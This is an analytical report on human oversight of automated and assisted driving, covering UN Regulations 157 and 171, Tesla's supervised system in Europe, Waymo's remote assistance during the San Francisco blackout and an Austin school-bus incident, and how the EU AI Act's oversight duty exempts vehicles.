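UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 driving. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes such a system as driving "instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). They came into force in January 2023, as recorded in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157, Amendment 4*.

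When the system meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, which asks the fallback user to take over, and keeps driving. If the user does not respond, the system begins to stop the car, but ordinarily no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping at once. The system must also check that the user is in the seat, belted and available to respond, because someone who is asleep cannot respond to a transition demand.

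Ten seconds is far longer than a driver has in an emergency, and the ADS remains responsible for driving during that time. But the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed longer. The rule therefore requires the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond, so safety doesn't depend entirely on the driver. A stopped car on a motorway is still a hazard, and a driver who grabs the wheel in the ninth second ends the automated driving before they understand what is happening on the road.

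To help the driver take back control, Regulation 157 also requires on-board displays in use for other activities to switch off when the system issues a transition demand, according to the UNECE text. This stops a film on the dashboard, but it doesn't switch off a handheld phone, and handheld devices were among the things that slowed drivers in taking over in the meta-analysis.

### How long may a driver look away?

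Driver assistance comes under a different regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The driver remains responsible throughout, so the car has to monitor the driver as well as the road. The original version of the regulation requires the car to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where they are looking. If the car cannot determine the driver's gaze, it may use head position instead.

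Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt a driver to look at the road once they have looked away for five seconds. If they continue to look away, it must escalate the warning within another three seconds by adding a sound or vibration. Within five seconds of the escalated warning, it must prompt the driver to take control. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must begin a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the first escalated warning. A driver could therefore look away for up to 18 seconds before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 650 metres in that time. Manufacturers may design the car to warn sooner.

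The rule for hands is looser. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with no hands on it, but it can delay the prompt by another five seconds if it can confirm that the driver is not looking away.

The 2018 Tempe crash is a useful test of these limits, although it predates the regulation, which covers production driver assistance, not prototype ADSs. The driver looked down six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. A car that waited the full five seconds would have warned her only as she looked up. The regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, for example by warning immediately, but it lets them choose how. This could have helped much earlier, because she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, seven times for at least three seconds.

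A driver's gaze is also only a rough guide to what they are thinking about. According to the regulation, current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver can count as visually engaged again after looking at a relevant area for as little as 200 milliseconds, which is hardly long enough to understand a busy junction.

In June 2026 the UN extended the rules with a second series of amendments, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation that opposed the changes, describes them in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Cars may start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but must hold it on other roads. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an April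 proposal to extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

This changes the driver's role from approving manoeuvres to something closer to vetoing them. Under the original regulation, the car was already supposed to announce a manoeuvre at least three seconds before starting it, where possible. An attentive driver can cancel an overtaking manoeuvre in that time, but if the driver has stopped paying attention, the car overtakes anyway.

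While the amendments were being drafted, China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This reply explains why the rules keep changing, but it isn't evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to an ADS.

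Norway's worry is reasonable, because assisted and automated cars now feel similar from the driver's seat. On a motorway, both steer, change lanes and leave the person's hands free. The fallback user in an automated car is allowed to read a message and has about ten seconds to take back control, but the driver of an assisted car isn't allowed to read anything and may have to correct a mistake without warning.

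### Supervised and hands-free systems in 2026

Europe has approved at least two systems that go further than conventional driver assistance. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-off driving on motorways under an exemption, according to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. In April 2026 RDW also approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

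The Dutch regulator RDW assessed the Tesla system for 18 months. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the assessment covered 1.6 million kilometres of European driving and more than 400 requirements, and that drivers in Europe must pass a tutorial and a quiz before using the system. Five more EU countries then accepted the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves. By October the total was seven, according to Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*.

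EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the applicant must show that new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Traficom expected a vote in October, and Germany's transport minister backed quick approval that month (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). The vote had not taken place as of 1 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date.

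RDW's safety argument depends heavily on the driver. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance "owing to the continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". RDW has also increased its supervision of the cars in use for the time being. ETSC objects that independent research has found no evidence that this kind of assistance adds safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. They can both be right, because RDW compares Tesla's system with other driver assistance, while ETSC compares it with an ordinary new car that brakes automatically in an emergency. Outsiders can't properly check RDW's comparison because, according to Popa, the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024.

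Whether a driver can step in in time also depends on settings unrelated to driver monitoring, such as how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported in November that RDW had approved reducing the maximum margin for Tesla's system in Europe from 50% to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, the old margin allowed 75 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² cannot stop for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, even if it reacts instantly. The new margin allows 55 km/h, which leaves about half a second to react.

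Drivers in the United States have used Tesla's system for longer, and the best-known recent evidence shows some of them failing to monitor it. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners sleeping or not paying attention while the system drove, 17 of which appeared online in 2026. NBC also found 13 citations that drivers had received in California. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". Tesla's cars track eyes, head movement and steering, but owners have defeated this with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves in front of the camera.

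The videos show that people can defeat the monitoring, but not how many do. People post videos because they are striking, and nobody knows how many hours of attentive driving went unfilmed. Even so, the owner's explanation closely matches the NTSB's description of complacency. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi has asked regulators whether the camera works when the driver covers it or wears sunglasses. He also objected to a message urging drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy, because they are then too tired to supervise the system.

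US federal authorities have two open investigations into Tesla's software, one about running red lights and another about failing to warn the driver, according to a letter from ETSC to European ministers. The NTSB published a finding on Ford's BlueCruise on 31 March 2026, after two fatal crashes in 2024. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* says that Europe has no equivalent body to investigate such crashes.

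### Can ordinary owners match test drivers?

Some people supervise automated cars successfully. The best evidence comes from robotaxi developers, which put trained test drivers behind the wheel for years before removing them.

In 2020 Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo published results from 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo then simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found 29 more. If the simulations are right, the operators prevented more contacts than occurred. Waymo did not expect any of the contacts, real or simulated, to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

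Even Uber's record looked good before the Tempe crash. The NTSB found 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

These figures show that people can catch many of a driving system's mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about rare, fatal ones. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles of driving, so a company could drive six million miles without a death and still be more dangerous than an average driver. Waymo also ran its simulations itself.

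Uber trained its test drivers for at least three weeks, including on a closed course with dummy pedestrians. Drivers had to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and could lose their jobs for using a phone. Until autumn 2017, each car also carried a second person who took notes on a laptop, a job Uber then gave to the driver. At the time of the crash, other companies, such as Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

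Training and rules were therefore not enough by themselves, and Uber had no one who would notice that the driver in Tempe had stopped watching. Short shifts would not have been enough either, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break, which seems far too long given the vigilance research.

After the crash, the company brought back the second person and installed cameras that alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking and limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, down from 72 km/h. The NTSB said that the second person and the cameras began to address the failures of oversight.

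An owner's car can have the camera, but no passenger is assigned to keep the owner alert, and no supervisor receives the report. Tesla's European drivers get a tutorial and a quiz instead of three weeks of training. Regulation 171 does impose one penalty. If a driver's prolonged inattention makes the car begin a safe stop more than once, the car must keep the assistance off for the rest of the drive. This penalty is much milder than losing a job, and it works only if the camera doesn't mistake a photograph for a face.

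Owners also have a harder job than test drivers because they must watch for mistakes that rarely happen, and better monitoring wouldn't change that. Prototype cars make mistakes often enough to keep a test driver busy, and finding those mistakes is the purpose of the trip. An owner is trying to get home in a car that has nearly always driven well. If the car needed the driver to intervene once every 30,000 kilometres, someone driving 15,000 kilometres a year would have to watch attentively for two years, on average, to catch one mistake, and might then have two seconds to respond.

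## What do remote staff do for driverless cars?

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat whose attention could lapse. When its ADS encounters something it cannot interpret, it alerts a person in an operations centre, who may be in another state or on another continent. Remote staff look at a car only when it sends a request for help, so they don't have to watch for years for one rare mistake, but they start each request knowing nothing about the car's situation.

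Remote staff mostly provide remote assistance. The SAE standard J3016, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), limits this to situations that the automated driving system (ADS) "cannot manage".

Much of the public information about remote staff comes from the seven companies' letters to Senator Markey. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries, compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers.

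### One request, from question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The ADS cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends the question to the operations centre, where it goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of request. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the ADS may also request help when it could confidently proceed alone, which is a wider use of assistance than the SAE definition suggests.

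The remote assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. At Zoox, assistants can also hear the car's surroundings and see the ADS's next planned action.

The simplest reply is a fact, such as which lane is closed. The assistant can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car had to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street, and the assistant guided it onto a private driveway, which the car would normally avoid. Other requests are much easier, such as checking whether a car is clean.

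While the ADS waits for a reply, it keeps control of the car and continues to work on the problem. Waymo says the ADS usually finds the answer before the assistant replies. The company describes the average time from request to reply as "a matter of seconds" but doesn't give a number. Waymo says it doesn't design these requests as a way to avoid collisions.

The ADS then compares the advice with what its sensors detect. Waymo describes a car that waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. If the advice doesn't solve the problem, the car may remain stopped until a roadside crew drives it away.

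At two companies, remote assistance comes close to per-decision review. A Motional car stops and proposes a plan, which the assistant can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes around a congested pick-up area. May Mobility's assistants approve manoeuvres that would take a car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. At both companies, the car carries out a plan only if the assistant and the ADS both accept it. Motional says these exchanges typically happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly, when a person has time to judge.

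Remote staff also respond to crashes and other emergencies. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Waymo leaves such cases to its most experienced assistants, all of whom work in the United States. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer at a shooting who spoke to Waymo while he switched off the ADS, then drove the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says the episode took less than three minutes.

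### Driving from a distance

Some companies can also move a stuck car remotely. Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control as a last resort. They can do so only if the car is travelling at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says it allows this because a car in a bad position would otherwise have to wait for the emergency services or a Tesla employee to move it.

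This is remote driving. If Tesla's staff took the same 1.3 seconds to react as the reviewer in the pedestrian example, a car at 16 km/h would travel about 7 metres before stopping. That is acceptable in an empty lane, but it is too far beside a crowded kerb unless the car also brakes for obstacles by itself.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle. At that speed, the same 1.3 seconds gives a stopping distance of just over a metre. The tool is arguably a limited form of remote driving, since a person decides when the car moves, but as of February 2026 Waymo had never used it outside training.

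### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Assuming each request takes 20 seconds, one assistant can answer 180 requests an hour and 70 can answer 12,600, which is about four an hour for each vehicle.

Seventy people cannot continuously watch 3,000 cars. An assistant who split their time equally among 43 cars would look at each one for 1.4 seconds a minute, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 800 metres between looks. In practice, some cars are parked or charging, but some assistants are busy with crashes and police calls.

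The same figures limit how much help the cars could receive. The fleet was giving about 400,000 rides a week, an average of 2,400 an hour, so if each request took 20 seconds, the assistants could answer at most about five per ride. That is too few for them to be secretly driving the cars, though they could still be helping on every ride.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked how often remote staff assist the cars and how often this changes the car's driving plan. All seven companies refused to say how often they intervene. Waymo called the information a trade secret. It also said that requests per mile had fallen, and argued that the number of requests isn't a meaningful measure of the automated driving system because the system resolves most of them itself. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only 6% by 2026.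 This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show how many requests remain.

Waymo's fleet has since grown, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With 70 assistants, each would have about 60 vehicles, but Waymo has said it will adjust staffing to demand. Better software should reduce demand, though expansion may increase it. In August, when Waymo operated in 15 US cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars kept meeting unexpected situations.

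### Why do queues form?

A staff large enough for the average hour can still be too small when many cars ask at once. Call centres estimate this with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators:

chance of waiting = X ÷ (S + X)

where X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A), and S is the sum of Aⁱ ÷ i! for every i from 0 to N − 1. N is the number of staff, and A is the number of requests an hour divided by the number one person can answer in an hour. The formula applies only while A is smaller than N. With 70 assistants and requests that take 20 seconds on average, it gives these results:

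| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,080 | 80% | 5% | 1.4 s |
| 11,340 | 90% | 29% | 2.9 s |
| 12,000 | 95% | 59% | 6 s |
| 18,900 | 150% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

A large staff copes well until it is almost fully occupied. If requests then arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. At 18,900 requests an hour, 1,050 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new request would take five minutes to reach a person, unless some of the cars solved their own problems first.

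The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. That is reasonable for cars that meet different obstacles in different streets, but not if a storm or power cut affects them all. Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every car were automated. He assumed that each car would need five minutes of help every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, Boston alone would need nearly eight times as many operators as Goodall estimated for the whole country.

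A system can also be designed so that one request occupies many people at once. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a system in which a car asks for help before it reaches a difficult spot. Computers simulate several ways the scene could develop, and a different person gives instructions for each. The car then has instructions ready when it arrives, which avoids some of the delay of asking on the spot. Despite the extra staff each request needs, Daw and colleagues found this much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

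### How many vehicles can one person support?

The number of vehicles one remote worker can support depends on whether the person drives or only gives advice. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated remotely driven lorries in the Netherlands. The simulated company needed at most 0.6 remote drivers per lorry to avoid any delay, so in the most demanding case one person could support fewer than two lorries, compared with the 43 cars per assistant at Waymo. Each person still drives only one lorry at a time, so the saving comes from sharing drivers between lorries.

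Software might help assistants choose which vehicles to check. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses short messages from the vehicles to identify which ones are likely to need an operator and to explain their situation. This could help an assistant understand a scene faster. It would not help with a car that had misread the road if the software detected nothing unusual in the car's messages.

The work is also tiring, though in a different way from watching a road where nothing happens. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) cites researchers who have begun to measure remote assistants' mental workload through eye movements, skin conductance and heart activity. A safe ratio of vehicles to people would also depend on how often the cars send requests for help, which the companies keep secret.

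Working conditions differ between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with a lunch break and other breaks. May Mobility's assistants work just under seven hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo lets assistants log out when they are tired and measures their accuracy and speed. Measuring speed makes sense for a service with a queue, but it could encourage assistants to answer before looking carefully.

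### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases, however, a car asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Because the car stayed at the junction until it got an answer, the assistant's reply worked as approval in those cases, although Waymo generally describes such replies as advice.

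In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that its cars had no notable problems with the dark signals in the first hours after noon. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

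Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that, under the Commission's definition, the cars could not end without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove away by itself, and people retrieved the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. Waymo also says some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

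The total number of dark signals was manageable. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. If Waymo had 70 assistants on duty and every crossing had needed a 20-second answer, they could have given all the answers in about 33 minutes. But if all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, the last would have waited almost four minutes, and about half would have waited more than two. The cars might then have needed help again at the next junction. The real waits may have been longer, because the assistants also served other cities and a gridlocked junction may take more than 20 seconds to assess.

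Emergency dispatchers have also had to wait on the phone for Waymo's staff. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls from the city's dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in all, most of it spent on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire, and others held up public transport, including one vehicle for 41 minutes.

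The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but warned that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records. Slow confirmations don't explain every incident. At about 2.20 pm, well before the surge in requests, firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking access to the burning substation.

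Once several cars had stopped, helping them one by one may not have been enough. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to move them in a particular order. A remote assistant who sees one car at a time cannot easily plan that order.

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two are hard to separate here because Waymo's managers could have withdrawn the cars earlier, but its engineers had also designed the cars to wait for remote staff who might be busy.

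Waymo has since reduced its reliance on confirmation. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also alerts its staff. The company said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and was changing them to suit its current scale. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would have more capacity.

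Having a person confirm a car's decision at one broken traffic light takes little time and might prevent a crash. In a blackout, every car may need confirmation at the same time, on streets with no room for stopped vehicles. Hiring more assistants would help, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Zoox says it can reduce the number of available taxis when its assistants become too busy. That limits new demand, but cars already on the road still need answers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to require proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

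### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

Three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a remote assistant responded in time but gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car drove past before the reply came. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody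 was hurt.

The ADS had already correctly stopped, and the human check meant to prevent a mistake led to one. Confirmation makes a car safer only if the person is right more often than the ADS when it requests confirmation, and is at least as careful to avoid the most serious errors. Passing a bus with its signals on could kill a child, whereas staying behind one that has already switched them off wastes a few seconds.

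The incident also exposes a weakness in the claim that the ADS can reject bad advice. Although the ADS can check a proposed path for cyclists because its sensors can detect them, it cannot so easily check a person's answer to a factual question that it could not resolve confidently itself. Waymo could have required a second opinion before the car moved, or programmed the car to wait until the stop arms folded away. Either rule would have reduced the reliance on one person's answer.

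The question's wording may also have contributed to the error. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so "No" could be the answer to either. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that companies must formalise remote guidance so that an ADS can interpret it without ambiguity. "No" was wrong under both readings, but two separate questions would at least have shown what the assistant had misunderstood.

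Investigators have not yet determined why the assistant made the mistake. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. The video may have been poor or outdated, but the car was stationary, so neither speed nor an approaching collision forced a quick reply.

Keeping people out of the decision might not have solved the problem. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software, but the January incidents still happened. The NTSB is investigating both the wider pattern of illegal passes and the assistant's answer.

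### Hidden dependence or an extra safeguard?

Critics see these cases as evidence that driverless cars depend on workers who are rarely mentioned in public and are not covered by any federal standard. Markey's office argues that frequent assistance would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, even if the assistants never control the cars directly. It also objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Representative Buddy Carter wrote to the Transportation Department asking it to investigate overseas staff (Office of Rep. Buddy Carter, 2026), and Markey has announced plans for legislation.

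The companies reply that the ADS remains the driver and can bring the car to a safe stop without help. Waymo says that it teaches its overseas assistants local American road rules and leaves emergencies to staff in the United States. The Autopian points out that Waymo had publicly described its remote assistance in 2024, almost two years before the Senate hearing that supposedly revealed it. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's own guidance on remote assistance.

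Both sides are partly right, because a car can depend on people for some things but not others. The delays and staffing figures support the companies' claim that assistants don't drive the cars or prevent imminent collisions. The blackout supports the critics' view that the service depends on people to keep traffic moving. A car that stops safely by itself can still block an ambulance, and hundreds of them can block a neighbourhood. In Austin, the car also relied on a person to decide whether it could legally proceed.

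The best measure of this dependence would be how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does. The total number of requests would be less useful, as Waymo argues, because the ADS resolves many of them itself. Markey asked for both figures and received neither. New California reporting rules won't supply them. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the rules define an immobilised vehicle as one that someone has to retrieve or drive away, on site or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and leaves after an assistant answers its request would not count.

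## Does the EU AI Act's human oversight duty apply to cars?

The AI Act's human oversight duty does not apply directly to cars. The Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems, and software that drives a car is almost certainly high-risk. But the Act exempts vehicles from this duty and instead requires the European Commission to take it into account when writing vehicle rules. A robotaxi company with too few remote assistants in Europe might break vehicle law, but not the Act's article on human oversight.

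The EU's Digital Omnibus law amended the Act in July 2026, so older descriptions may be out of date. The table compares the provisions that matter for cars with the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full.

| Provision | Effect since 27 July 2026 | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively | Not the wording, but for AI in products the article now applies from 2 August 2028 |
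| Annex I, Section B | Lists product laws, including those on motor vehicles | Added machinery |
| Article 2(2) | Exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from most of the Act | Added Articles 60a, 110 and 111 to the few that still apply |
| Articles 107 and 109 | The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account in vehicle rules | Not the wording, but set 27 July 2026 as the starting date |

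### High-risk but exempt

Article 6(1) sets two conditions for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by an Annex I law, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third party to assess the product. Type approval, which a public authority carries out, appears to meet the second condition.

A safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives lane assistance as an example. A manufacturer may offer it to make driving more pleasant, but it can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly. The Omnibus has since excluded AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that steers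 or brakes therefore still counts, but software that only looks for a faster route probably doesn't. This puts the boundary roughly between choosing a destination or route and driving there.

Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to AI in Section B products. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* still lists Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, the EU's main laws on approving motor vehicles, in Section B. Article 14 therefore does not apply to cars, whether they have driver assistance or an ADS.

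The exemption is older than the Omnibus. The German car industry association, VDA, supported it in *Artificial Intelligence Act* in July 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. It also warned that a need for "continuous human monitoring" could complicate the adoption of automated driving. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concluded that the Act would not apply directly to AI covered by vehicle approval law.

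Article 2(2) will still exempt vehicles from Article 14 after 2 August 2028, when the Article 6(1) classification starts to apply to AI in products. Some accounts of the amended law suggest otherwise. For example, ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from a European partnership on transport technology, says high-risk obligations for "vehicle safety components" take effect on that date.

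AI that manages traffic from outside the car has no such exemption. ERTICO gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of systems that must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. A city that controls its traffic lights with AI might therefore have to arrange human oversight of that system, although the Act would not require it for a driverless taxi.

Under an exception in the new Article 60a, member states may let manufacturers test vehicle AI in real conditions to check whether it meets Articles 8 to 15, which include the oversight duty. A state that allows this must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require the manufacturer to agree on a testing plan with the authority. A carmaker could thus test its system against a duty that doesn't bind it. The reason given in the Omnibus's recitals (the numbered paragraphs that explain a law) is that sector laws are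 expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

### What does "taken into account" require?

Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act each add a sentence to a vehicle law, saying that the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" in delegated or implementing acts that deal with AI safety components. These acts are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers given to it in a law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* shows that Article 107 concerns delegated acts under the general law on vehicle approval. The European Commission's *Article 109* concerns implementing acts under Regulation 2019/2144, the legal basis for the EU's rules on automated driving.

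The most natural reading is that the Commission must consider Article 14 but need not copy it. According to Recital 49 of the original Act, which SpringLex (2024) links to these amendments, the Commission should respect each sector's technical features and not interfere with its existing approval system. The Commission could decide that continuous monitoring makes no sense for a driverless taxi and require something else, or decide that existing vehicle rules already provide enough oversight. Neither article sets a deadline or obliges the Commission to write a new vehicle rule.

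The Omnibus is much stricter about machinery than about cars. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must have rules in force that "ensure" the relevant high-risk requirements "are reflected" in machinery law, with a consistent level of protection. Ståhl and Romani (2026) still object, in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, that workers must wait up to two years for legal safeguards. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The EU has set no date or required result for cars, although it already has detailed safety rules for automated driving.

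The Commission has had little time to act on the duty. In March 2026 it amended its automated driving rules using the power that Article 109 covers, and the amendment's recitals don't mention the AI Act. But Articles 107 and 109 did not apply until almost five months later. According to a memorandum from the UK Government (2026), the Commission also adopted a delegated act under the general vehicle approval law on 23 March, before the duty began. No vehicle act since July appears to cite the duty. The draft guidelines on high-risk AI cover all products and leave open whether more detailed sector guidance will follow.

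A missing reference to the AI Act is weak evidence, because the Commission could adopt similar requirements without mentioning the Act. The March rules already require tests in which a person overrides or deactivates automated valet parking from inside or outside the car.

In its 2023 article *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*, Bird & Bird expected several of the Act's requirements to apply to vehicles through delegated acts. Two years later, Taylor Wessing found no drafts of such rules and was unsure how closely they would match the Act. That is still uncertain, so manufacturers have to guess what Article 14 might one day mean for cars.

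### Two people must confirm a face match

If the Commission does adapt Article 14 for cars, much will depend on how it interprets the article. In *The illusion of human supervision*, de Lemos Campos takes "effectively overseen" to mean essentially "constantly supervised", and concludes that human oversight of automated vehicles is largely an illusion because people cannot stay alert while watching a system that rarely fails. The German car industry interpreted the requirement similarly in 2023, though it was worried about the burden on manufacturers.

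The evidence on attention supports de Lemos Campos, but the wording of Article 14 doesn't support constant supervision as a general rule. Paragraph 3 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". Requiring that people be able to override a system is also different from requiring them to check each of its outputs.

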